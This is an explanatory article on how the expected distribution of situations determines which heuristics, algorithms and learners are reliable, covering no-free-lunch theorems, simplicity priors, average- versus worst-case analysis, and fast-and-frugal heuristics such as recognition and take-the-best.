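# Heuristics and the situations they are built for: how the expected environment decides which methods are reliable

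## Methods, situations and expected distributions

A method of acting or drawing conclusions can work well in one situation and badly in another. Judging whether a method is good therefore requires knowing which situations it will be used in, how often each will arise and how bad a failure would be in each. Decision theorists, psychologists who study rules of thumb, computer scientists who compare algorithms and engineers who train AI systems have all had to deal with this problem, mostly using their own terms.

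For example, Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, compares the running times of two algorithms for sorting a list. InsertionSort takes each item in turn and moves it back to its place among the items before it. MergeSort splits the list in two, sorts both halves and merges them. For a list of n items, MergeSort takes time proportional to n log n whatever the order, while InsertionSort takes time proportional to n if the list is already sorted and to n² in general. With 1,000 items, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 steps for MergeSort, and either 1,000 or 1,000,000 for InsertionSort. InsertionSort is therefore faster on average if more than about 99.1% of the lists a program receives are already sorted, and MergeSort is faster otherwise. More generally, Roughgarden argues that for almost any two algorithms, and any measure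 of performance, each does better than the other on some inputs. The no-free-lunch theorem takes this idea to its limit by averaging over all possible problems.

### Terms

A method here is any fixed way of choosing an action or drawing an inference, from a rule of thumb to a trained AI model. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, formally defines a method as a rule that assigns an action to every situation. A situation is one case the method may face, whether an input, a task or a state of the world. A doctor's rule can call for different drugs for different patients and still be a fixed method, because the mapping from patients to drugs stays the same.

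A heuristic is a method that saves information or computation by relying on regularities in the situations its user expects. "Take the motorway" is a good heuristic for getting to work as long as the motorway is usually clear. A general procedure works out the answer afresh for each situation. For example, a route search looks up the traffic on every route, adds up the times and picks the quickest. A general procedure relies less on which situations are common, but it usually needs more information or computation. The difference is one of degree, since the route search also fails if the map is out of date.

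The expected distribution gives the probability of each situation that a method was designed, selected or trained for. It can be an explicit forecast, but often it is just the mix of cases that happened to be in the data. The deployment distribution gives the probability of each situation in which the method is actually used. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early case from a handwriting-recognition competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. Census workers had written the training samples, but high-school students wrote the official test samples. Systems that misread fewer than 1% of held-out samples of the census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students' writing.

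A designer may want the training distribution to differ from the deployment distribution. Novikov gives a toy case with four situations that occur in use with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The learner masters a situation by seeing it once, and nothing carries over from one situation to another. With only two training examples, sampling in proportion to real use gives the learner a 57.5% chance of knowing the next situation it meets, against 43.8% if all four situations are equally likely in training. With twenty examples, equal sampling does better, at 99.7% against 97.6%, because a learner trained in proportion to use has very likely seen the common situations by then, and its remaining failures are mostly in the rare ones. Real learners violate the strong assumption that nothing carries over all the time, but the example still shows that copying the deployment distribution is not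 automatically the best way to prepare for it.

### The value of a method

The dependence on situations fits in one line:

V(h; P) = Σₛ P(s) · u(h, s) − c(h)

Here h is the method, s is a situation, P(s) is the probability of s, and Σ means adding up over all situations. The utility u(h, s) is a number for how good the result of using h in s is. The running cost c(h) is the time, energy, money or attention that one use of h takes on average, expressed in the same units as u. V(h; P) is then the average result, net of running cost, that a user can expect from h when situations arrive with the probabilities P.

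In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian use the same weighted sum for the value of a computer agent over a set of possible environments. They also show that the sum needs a penalty for running time, since a chess program that searches every line to the end would find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. For tasks with a constant penalty per second of delay, they prove that the best program is the single decision procedure with the highest quality after subtracting its time penalty.

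When there is a deadline instead of a penalty for time used, the effect of taking longer depends on the task. For example, three procedures might take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and return answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, respectively. If the answer is due after six seconds, the five-second procedure is the best choice, although the seven-second one would give a better answer if there were more time.

Psychologists have arrived at nearly the same expression for human thinking. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) describes a version called resource rationality. Under this version, people should choose, from the heuristics their brains can carry out, the one with the highest expected utility in their environment after subtracting the opportunity cost of the time and mental resources it takes.

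The stakes in a situation are how much is lost if the method fails there, and they enter the formula through u. If u(h, s) is the negative of the chance of failure in s times the stakes in s, then V is the negative of the expected loss, minus the running cost. Because frequency and stakes multiply, a situation that is a hundred times rarer than another but has a hundred times the stakes carries the same weight in the sum.

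### Three objectives

Averaging over P is only one way to judge a method by its results. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) connects the usual alternatives to classical decision theory, where they are named after Laplace, Wald and Savage. The invented scores below, where higher is better, show how the alternatives can disagree. They leave out the resources needed to run each method.

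| Method | Common situation (90%) | Unusual situation (8%) | Near-hopeless situation (2%) | Average score | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 2 | 1 | 9.18 | 1 | 5 |
| General method | 8 | 7 | 0 | 7.76 | 0 | 2 |

The average-case objective is to choose the method that performs best on average over the expected distribution. By this measure the shortcut wins, 9.18 to 7.76, but the result is only as reliable as the percentages at the top of the columns. Under Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, someone who has no idea of the probabilities should weight the columns equally, and then the general method wins, 5 to 4.33. *Distributional Analysis* (2020) accordingly considers the case for tailoring an algorithm to one distribution strongest when people understand that distribution well, for instance from plenty of recent and representative data.

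Wald's worst-case objective is to choose the method that performs best in its worst situation. It needs no probabilities, which Roughgarden considers its great merit, because a good worst-case guarantee spares users from working out which inputs matter to them. In the table, the shortcut wins by 1 to 0 under this objective, but only because of a situation in which neither method achieves much. Without that column, the general method would win by 7 to 2. If no method can achieve anything in some situation, all methods have the same worst score and the rule cannot rank them, as *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) notes of such ties.

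The simplex method, a standard way of solving large planning problems with linear constraints, routinely handles millions of variables. But Klee and Minty showed in 1972 that it takes exponential time on some contrived problems. Roughgarden observes that worst-case analysis, taken at face value, favors the ellipsoid method, which cannot compete with simplex in practice.

Regret is the gap between what a method achieves in a situation and the best that could be achieved there. If we take the better of the two scores in each column as the best achievable, the shortcut's regrets are 0, 5 and 0, and the general method's are 2, 0 and 1. Savage's minimax-regret objective is to choose the method whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the general method. The near-hopeless situation hardly matters under this objective, because no method could have done much better in it.

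Minimax regret can rank methods differently from the average score because it uses each method's largest regret. Averaging the regrets over P would give the same ranking as averaging the scores, since the best achievable score in each situation doesn't depend on the method chosen. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state the corresponding identity for trained agents that can observe which situation they are in. Minimax regret also requires knowing or estimating the best achievable result in every situation. Like the worst-case objective, it ignores how often situations occur, so a large regret in a one-in-a-billion situation can determine which method is chosen.

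### A worked example

Suppose a shortcut errs in 1% of common situations and in every rare one. A general method errs in 5% of all situations, common or rare. Let r be the share of situations that are rare, let every error cost one unit, and leave running costs aside for the moment. The expected losses per situation are:

Shortcut: 0.01(1 − r) + r = 0.01 + 0.99r

General method: 0.05(1 − r) + 0.05r = 0.05

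The two methods' error rates are equal when 0.99r = 0.04, so r = 0.04/0.99 ≈ 0.0404. The shortcut errs less often than the general method until rare situations make up about 4.0% of cases, or one in 25. At r = 1%, the shortcut errs in just under 2% of cases, less than half as often as the general method.

Now let a failure in a rare situation cost 100 units, with everything else as before:

Shortcut: 0.01(1 − r) + 100r = 0.01 + 99.99r

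General method: 0.05(1 − r) + 100 · 0.05r = 0.05 + 4.95r

Setting these equal gives 95.04r = 0.04, so the switch comes at r ≈ 0.042%, or roughly one case in 2,400. At r = 1%, where the shortcut looked good, its error rate is unchanged, but its expected loss is now about 1.01 units per case, ten times the general method's 0.10.

Writing k for the cost of a rare failure, the crossover for any stakes is

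r / (1 − r) = (0.05 − 0.01) / (k · 0.95) ≈ 0.042 / k

The left-hand side is the odds of a rare situation. Each doubling of the stakes halves the odds at which the shortcut stops being worth using. This crossover rises when the general method takes more resources to run. An extra 0.02 units per use raises it from 4.0% to about 6.1% with equal stakes, and from 0.042% to about 0.063% with the hundredfold stakes.

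Someone with the worst-case objective can ignore these percentages, because the shortcut always fails in its worst situation and the general method therefore wins for any r, however small. With an average-case objective, choosing the better method requires knowing r, and a small r is hard to measure. At the 0.042% crossover, a test on 1,000 randomly drawn cases contains no rare situation about two times in three, and the shortcut then appears better by a wide margin.

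### Training, rewards and use

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output for each input, to lower its average error on a set of examples. The developers then rely on the model also doing well on other cases. A reward is a numerical score for how good an action was, and it doesn't show what the right action would have been. In reinforcement learning, training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, even when the score comes long after the action.

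AI systems are usually deployed in a different range of situations from the one developers trained and tested them on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that in complex, open-ended settings training can no longer cover everything an agent will meet. This makes goal misgeneralization possible, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. For language models, the passage of time alone creates a gap between the expected and deployment distributions, because the models learn from old text and answer new questions. Thomas and colleagues trained separate small models on single years of web text and found that their predictions got worse as the distance between training year and test year grew, and more so when the test year came later. Older test results are also less useful for predicting new ones. Across 19 models and 12 dated collections of tasks,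 the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years. The problem is more acute for safety tests, because they are meant to rule something out. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with a sample of ordinary chatbot queries and found that the test prompts occupied a narrow region measurably apart from the queries. A clean result on such a test gives no information about deployment without a further assumption linking the two distributions. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, concludes that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

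## Why no method is reliable in every environment

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner does well in every environment, so the expected distribution matters. David Wolpert proved the best-known version in 1996, for a learner that is given the correct labels of some inputs and has to predict the rest. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the result for problems with two labels. If every possible labelling is equally likely, every learner correctly labels an average of 50% of the inputs it has not seen.

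In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready published a counterpart for search, where an algorithm tries candidates one at a time and looks for a high score. Suppose that every assignment of scores to candidates is equally likely, and that the algorithm never tries a candidate twice and is judged only by the scores it finds. Then any two search algorithms do equally well on average, so one that moves towards better candidates does no better than one that moves towards worse ones.

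A textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) does not use the average. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly, even though another learner gets everything right. This version needs no assumption about which tasks are likely, so it also doesn't show whether anyone will ever meet the bad task.

### Three inputs and eight labellings

Three inputs, A, B and C, each have a label of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labellings. A learner gets the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. If A and B have the same label, a "repeater" predicts that label for C and a "contrarian" predicts the opposite. If A and B have different labels, both learners predict 0.

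| Labels of A, B, C | Repeater's prediction for C | Contrarian's prediction for C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 (right) | 0 (right) |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 (right) | 0 (right) |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 (right) |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) |

Each learner predicts C correctly in four of the eight possible labellings, as any other learner would. For any given labels of A and B, there are two possible labellings, one with C = 0 and one with C = 1, and any prediction is right for only one of them.

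Now let the constant labellings, 000 and 111, have a combined probability of q, split equally, and let the other six share the rest equally. The chances of being right are:

Repeater: q + (1 − q)/3

Contrarian: 2(1 − q)/3

If all eight labellings are equally likely, the probability q of a constant labelling is 1/4, and both learners score 1/2. At q = 1/2, the repeater is right two-thirds of the time and the contrarian one-third, and no other learner can beat the repeater. If q is below 1/4, the contrarian scores higher than the repeater.

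An uneven distribution isn't enough to make one learner better than another. If 000 and 001 each have a probability of 40% and the other six share the remaining 20% equally, C is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever A and B are, so every learner is right half the time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, make the same point about a wider class of symmetric distributions. Learning helps only if the labels a learner has seen carry information about the ones it hasn't.

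### Inductive bias

The repeater and the contrarian make different predictions from the same data because they have different inductive biases, which are built-in preferences among rules that fit the data equally well. Every learner that makes definite predictions has such a bias, and so does a rule of thumb such as take-the-best, which compares two options on the most reliable cue that separates them.

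*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows how hard it is to justify a bias from the data alone. In its example, the inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible outputs.

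Most people who see a function map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11 would guess f(x) = x. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits just as well, and it gives 9 for the input 0. We can't rule it out just by choosing from a small family of rules, which is the usual advice because a large family can fit almost anything. The straight lines a·x + b form a family of 361 rules, but so do the cubics x³ − 4x² + a·x + b, which include the second rule. Learning theory gives both families the same protection against overfitting (doing much worse on new data than on the training data), but no reason to expect that the lines contain the right answer and the cubics don't.

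If every sequence of problems is equally likely, the past success of lines is no guide to whether they will work on the next problem. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that past problems are themselves data points in a larger learning problem, so the same counting argument applies to them. They also apply it to a toy model of evolution, in which each creature computes a fixed function and survives the day only if it answers that day's question correctly. If the first generation contains all functions in equal proportions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection can strengthen a useful bias only if the first generation already contains some functions in greater proportion than others.

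### The objection from regularity

The main objection to the theorems is that a uniform distribution over problems describes a world without regularities. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, under this distribution, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after 1,000 years of blue skies. No learner could be useful in that world, so nobody needs one for it. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) makes a related argument using Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If the entropy is known to be low, the distribution can't be uniform and the original theorem no longer applies, although a modified version still holds for some sizes of training set.

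Goldblum and colleagues try to measure how far real data are from uniform. They use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program in some fixed language that prints a given string. A string of a million ones has a very short program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At most one in 512 strings of a given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

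Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but the size of a compressed file, including the decompression program, gives an upper limit on it. Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 MB by this measure. After they randomly shuffled the data, the same procedure needed 837 MB. A collection of recorded speech took 8.36 GB before shuffling and 9.69 GB after. If the reviews had been uniformly random text, the probability of compressing them this much would have been less than one in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion.

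They then prove a no-free-lunch theorem directly from compressibility. Take n inputs with labels drawn uniformly at random from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c)

A classifier that predicts labels well can also compress them. Random labels are incompressible, so the classifier's own description must be at least as long as the space it saves, up to a small constant. This limits how far its average loss can fall below ln C, the loss from guessing at random among C classes. With a million random binary labels and a classifier that takes 8,000 bits to describe, the improvement on guessing is at most about 0.8%, ignoring the small terms. This limit does not apply to compressible labels.

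Compressible data would not help a learner that preferred complicated rules, so Goldblum and colleagues also looked for a preference for simplicity in neural networks. They turned each row of data tables, on subjects such as airline delays, into an image with one pixel per feature and trained image-recognition networks on these images. The networks did well although the images had no spatial structure, and a mathematical bound based on the compressibility of the trained networks accounted for most of their accuracy. In another test, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions had a stronger preference for simple sequences.

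GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, so they also generated a million ten-bit sequences with untrained GPT-2 networks, each with random parameters. Simple sequences were again exponentially more common, and pre-trained GPT-2 favored them even more strongly. But they measured simplicity only by the length of the shortest block that produces the sequence when repeated, so a network that merely tends to repeat itself would also appear to favor simplicity. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, discusses a broader experiment from 2025, in which Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random and looked at which true-or-false functions it computed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its length after compression by a standard algorithm.

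Critics mostly accept these findings but dispute the explanation. Any probability distribution corresponds to some code that gives likelier things shorter descriptions, so any learner prefers simplicity in some language. Sterkenburg therefore treats the match between networks and one type of compression as a starting point, and asks which kinds of data this bias suits. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise treats the choice of language as part of the bias. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what the "low complexity" of real data is relative to, and add that an argument from past success faces the no-free-lunch result for past problems.

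This seems right as a point about ultimate justification, but it barely weakens the practical finding that one type of network does far better than chance on data from many unrelated sources. Anyone who already accepts that the world will stay roughly as regular as it has been can use that finding.

### A free lunch under a simplicity prior

Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform distribution with the Solomonoff prior, which favours simple problems. One way to define it is to feed coin tosses to a universal computer, which can run any program, and record how often each output appears. A particular program of 20 bits turns up about once in a million tries and one of 30 bits about once in a billion, so outputs with short programs are much more likely. The closely related universal distribution gives a string x the weight 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is its complexity. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov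 Complexity* explains that it is called universal because, up to a constant factor, it gives every string at least as much probability as any computable distribution does.

Under the Solomonoff prior, some learners beat chance. The proof extends the three-input example. Suppose a learner knows the labels of all but a fixed number of inputs, and all the known labels are 1. The rule "always 1" has a short program, so its probability stays above some fixed value however many inputs there are. A rule that assigns 1 to every known input and 0 to some of the others needs a program that specifies the exceptions, so its probability shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With enough inputs, predicting 1 for the rest is therefore more likely to be correct. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it guarantees only that the average error is below 50%.

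A classifier can pick the simplest rule consistent with its training labels. If those labels are a small random sample, its error rate is at most roughly twice the complexity of the true rule, in bits, divided by the number of labels. For a 1,000-bit rule and 100,000 labels, this bound is about 2%, plus some constants.

The training sample has to be random, or at least broad. In one example, the inputs are the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, and the label is the first bit. If the training data are the first eight strings, every label is 0, so the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. With a random half of the strings, the classifier would very likely find the right rule. The choice of computer also matters on such a small example, but the effect fades at around a thousand inputs. So even in a simple world, a learner with the right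 bias can fail if the inputs in use differ from those in training.

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) argues for a simplicity-weighted distribution in search as well. But no program can carry out either the ideal classifier or Solomonoff's method of prediction exactly, and every predictor that can run on a computer fails on some regular sequence. Sterkenburg gives a short form of Hilary Putnam's argument for this. Given any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of at most 50%. The predictor never does better than even odds on this sequence, even though the sequence follows a definite rule. The program that generates the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a simple predictor fails on a fairly simple sequence.

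### Simple for which computer?

A program can be short for one universal computer and long for another. The standard defence is the invariance theorem: switching computers changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant, because one computer can run a program that imitates the other. The number of errors that Solomonoff's method makes on a sequence with a computable rule depends on the sequence's complexity, so switching computers adds at most a constant number of errors. But Sterkenburg notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the two computers.

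An agent that acts has no such guarantee. Leike and Hutter study AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). AIXI is a theoretical agent that picks the actions with the highest expected reward under a mixture of all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. They show that a bad choice of the computer used to define simplicity can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy.

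Their construction adds one environment with a very high prior weight. This environment behaves like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent gives this environment a probability of 91%. The expected reward from deviating is then at most 0.09, so an agent that expects more than 0.1 from following the policy will never deviate. It will also never learn that deviating would not have ended its rewards, because the two environments look identical as long as it follows the policy.

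This also undermines Shane Legg and Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence, which scores an agent by its average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Leike and Hutter show that any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the top score if a suitable computer is used to measure simplicity, while AIXI, built for a different computer, comes arbitrarily close to the bottom.

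These computers are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call one of their constructions unnatural, but nobody has found a neutral definition of a natural one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that a short program on some reference computer can imitate the chosen computer, but notes that this only moves the choice to the reference computer. A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore, so that it sometimes tries actions it expects to be harmful. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts on it for a while. Exploring is risky in environments where a mistake really is irreversible.

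### When average cases are as hard as the worst

Simplicity weighting helps with accuracy, but it disadvantages heuristics that save computing time. In 1992, Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved that, under the universal distribution, an algorithm's average running time equals its worst-case running time up to a constant factor.

The argument is short. Let T(n) be the longest time that an algorithm takes on any input of length n. A small program can find the slowest input by running the algorithm on every input of that length and printing the first one that takes time T(n). If this program has d bits, the slowest input has a probability of at least about 2^(−d) among inputs of its length, so

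average time ≥ 2^(−d) · T(n)

and d doesn't grow with n. The constant can be tiny. If d is 100, the factor is about 10⁻³⁰, and the result means little for an algorithm whose worst case is only moderately slow. But if the worst case takes 2ⁿ steps, the average for inputs of 200 bits is already at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) presents a version for errors. Suppose a fast heuristic answers yes-or-no questions that some slower program can always answer correctly. "The first question of length n that the heuristic gets wrong" is a short description, so under the universal distribution that question has a probability of at least about 1/(n log² n). The slower program must exist so that the heuristic's answers can be compared with it, but nobody has to run it in practice. If the heuristic's total error probability at length n is below 1/n³, it can make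 mistakes at only finitely many lengths, and therefore on only finitely many questions.

A heuristic depends on its bad cases being rare. The universal distribution gives more weight to cases with shorter descriptions, and "the cases where this method fails" is a short description, so those cases can't be very rare under it. For example, Klee and Minty constructed problems that make the simplex method slow. A short procedure generates these problems, so they would be common under the universal distribution. The method's speed in practice is therefore evidence that real planning problems don't follow that distribution.

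A plausible reason for the difference is that the program that finds a method's worst input, though short, may have to run for an enormous time. Bogdanov and Trevisan mention the argument that any distribution found in nature should be one that an efficient process can sample from, and the universal distribution may not be. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) considers only efficient processes. If a problem is easy on average for every distribution that an efficient process can produce, then the time needed for a given input grows with the gap between the length of its shortest fast-running description and that of its shortest description of any kind. Antunes and Fortnow showed this in 2009 under an unproved assumption, and the 2022 paper proves a version without it. Inputs can therefore remain hard only if they have a short description that takes a very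 long time to generate them.

### General intelligence

A general-purpose algorithm is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems, though people often cite them to argue that one is impossible. A system can be good at nearly every problem people have and still perform at chance on average over all possible problems, because almost all of those are noise. The theorems also don't show that each task needs a human expert to choose a specialised method. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a program chose among 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 held-out examples, there would be a more than 99% probability that the winner's error rate on new data from the same source was within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test.

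The theorems rule out a learner that is general without making assumptions. A general learner works across many tasks because the tasks share some structure and its bias fits that structure. The range of tasks it can handle depends on the world as well as on the learner. The theorems don't establish how much better one learner is than another on the problems that actually occur.

Ebtekar and colleagues give Solomonoff's method all the information its designer has, and prove that a rival can beat it only to the extent that the rival's code contains further information about the data. Since no program can create such information, no method the designer could realistically build would predict substantially better, given unlimited computing time. They see some evidence that modern AI systems approximate this ideal. Sterkenburg doubts that this comparison means much, because for any working predictor,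 some choice of universal computer makes it count as an approximation. Giving the method the designer's information makes that choice less arbitrary, but the guarantee still doesn't apply to programs with limited computing time, which are the only ones anyone can deploy.

The two sides agree that a learner's bias can't come from its training data alone. Some researchers have trained networks on the output of random programs to teach them something close to Solomonoff's method, and the networks also did well on new inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the data can't fully explain this, since a network could fit any set of training inputs and still behave arbitrarily on other inputs. Its behaviour on those inputs depends on the bias of its architecture and training procedure, and developers of large networks have mostly not chosen that bias explicitly.

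## How simple rules exploit the structure of their environment

Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in people and computers, compared mind and environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, since looking at only one blade doesn't explain how scissors cut. *Environments That Make Us Smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2007) starts from this comparison to study ecological rationality, the fit between a heuristic and the environment where it is used. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a heuristic that fits every environment, so researchers have to specify which features of an environment make a given heuristic succeed or fail.

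For example, a fielder can catch a ball by looking at it, starting to run and adjusting speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. This brings the fielder to the place where the ball lands, without estimating its speed, its spin or the wind. Gigerenzer and Brighton, in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), point out that the rule works only if the ball is already high in the air. If someone has just hit the ball, the fielder instead has to run so that its image rises at a constant rate.

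The usual explanation for heuristics is that people accept some loss of accuracy to save time and effort. In the formula V(h; P), a heuristic would then have a lower utility u but make up for it with a lower c, the time and effort needed to run it. Gigerenzer and Brighton make the stronger claim that in some environments a rule that uses less information predicts better, even if gathering information and computing took no time or effort.

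### The recognition heuristic

*Fast and Frugal Heuristics* (Bishop 2006) describes an experiment in which Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. All of the German students correctly answered San Diego, compared with 62% of the American students, though the Germans presumably knew less about American cities.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer's explanation is the recognition heuristic, by which someone who recognises only one of two options infers that it has the higher value. Only someone who is partly ignorant can use it. Its accuracy depends on the recognition validity α, the share of such pairs in which the recognised option really is higher. The heuristic beats guessing if α is above 0.5. This is true for city sizes because people hear more about large cities than small ones.

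When people recognise both options, they have to rely on other knowledge. The knowledge validity, β, is the share of these pairs that they get right. If α is greater than β, a person who recognises every option would do better by recognising fewer.

For example, ten cities form 45 pairs. Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.6. Someone who recognises all ten cities uses knowledge for every pair and gets 60% right. Someone who recognises nine can use recognition for the nine pairs that include the unknown city, which raises the score to 64%. Someone who recognises six gets

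24 · 0.8 + 15 · 0.6 + 6 · 0.5 = 31.2 pairs right out of 45

or about 69%. The 24 pairs have one recognised city, the 15 have two, and the remaining 6 have none, so the person has to guess. With fewer than six recognised cities, guessing becomes more common and the score falls again. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same as a person learns more names, which need not be true.

In sports, too, the best competitors are usually the best known. Todd and Gigerenzer report that picking the player whose name more tennis novices recognized correctly predicted 72% of the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, compared with 69% for the Wimbledon experts' ratings.

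People also seem to notice when recognition is uninformative. In an experiment by Pohl that Gigerenzer and Brighton describe, recognition was a good guide to the population of Swiss cities (α = 0.86) but almost useless for their distance from Interlaken (α = 0.51). The share of participants who relied on recognition was 89% for population and 54% for distance.

Richter and Späth doubted that people ignore everything except recognition. They taught German participants that some well-known American cities had no international airport, and that having one is a strong sign of a large population. Participants still chose the recognised city over an unrecognised one 82% of the time, compared with 95% and 98% in the other conditions. Richter and Späth concluded that people combine recognition with other knowledge. Gigerenzer and Brighton looked at each participant's choices and found that nine had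 followed recognition in all 32 critical choices and eight more in all but one, so a minority produced most of the drop. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many people use the heuristic and that some don't.

### Take-the-best

Take-the-best is a heuristic for choosing between two options about which a person knows several facts. It uses yes-or-no cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. The validity of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs in which the two options differ on it. The heuristic has three steps:

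1. Look up the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the options differ.
3. Choose the option that this cue favours.

If the options don't differ on any cue, the person guesses.

Bishop illustrates the steps with homelessness rates in American cities. The best cue is rent control. Los Angeles has it and Chicago doesn't, so take-the-best picks Los Angeles as the city with more homelessness. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so take-the-best moves to the second cue, a low vacancy rate, and picks Chicago. Los Angeles and New York differ only on the sixth and last cue, a low supply of public housing, so take-the-best uses that cue and picks Los Angeles. It gets one of the six possible pairs among these four cities wrong, picking New York over Chicago because New York has rent control.

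A weighted sum would instead add up the weights of all the cues in an option's favour. Suppose four cues have the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that each weight is greater than all the later ones together. If option A has only the first cue and option B has the other three, A still wins by 8 to 7. If the options tie on the first cue, the second outweighs the remaining two in the same way, and so on down the list. The weighted sum therefore always chooses the same option as take-the-best. Researchers call such weights noncompensatory, because later cues can't compensate for an earlier one.

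If the weights are instead 11, 9, 8 and 7, take-the-best still chooses A, but B has the higher weighted sum, 24 to 11. If the weighted sum correctly describes the world, take-the-best gets this pair wrong.

Such conflicts are rarer than you might expect from the weights. Four yes-or-no cues allow 16 profiles and 240 ordered pairs of different profiles. With the nearly equal weights, the two methods disagree on only 18 of those pairs, or 7.5%. In most of the others, the later cues agree with the deciding cue or are split between the options. The share of conflicts grows if there are many nearly equal cues.

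Real data show a similar pattern. Şimşek checked 51 data sets in 2013 for noncompensatory weights and for two related conditions under which one cue gives the same answer as a weighted sum. In half of the data sets, at least one condition held in 90% or more of the comparisons.

### Tests on new data

Agreement with a weighted sum can explain why take-the-best does about as well as a more complicated method, but not why it would do better. In 1999, Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared several methods on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. One task was to predict which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method on one part of the data and tested it on the rest (cross-validation). Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the average results in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, and Bishop gives those of a Bayesian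 network that Martignon and Laskey tested on 20 data sets.

| Method | Correct on training data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist (take-the-best with cues in random order) | 69% | 65% |
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying (counts the cues for each option) | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression (estimates a weight for each cue) | 77% | 68% |
| Bayesian network (models how the cues depend on one another) | 79% | 74% |

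Regression fitted the training data better than take-the-best, but its accuracy fell nine percentage points on new data, compared with four for take-the-best. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, while regression used every available cue, an average of 7.7. Checking cues in order of validity, rather than at random as the minimalist heuristic does, raised accuracy on new data from 65% to 71%.

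Bishop warns that such scores can look more impressive than they are. Guessing would get 50%, so take-the-best's lead over guessing is 21 points and the Bayesian network's is 24. By that measure, take-the-best is about an eighth worse than the network. That loss of accuracy may be acceptable for a method that someone can use without a computer. The table therefore supports the claim that a simple rule can beat a standard statistical method, but not that it beats every complicated one.

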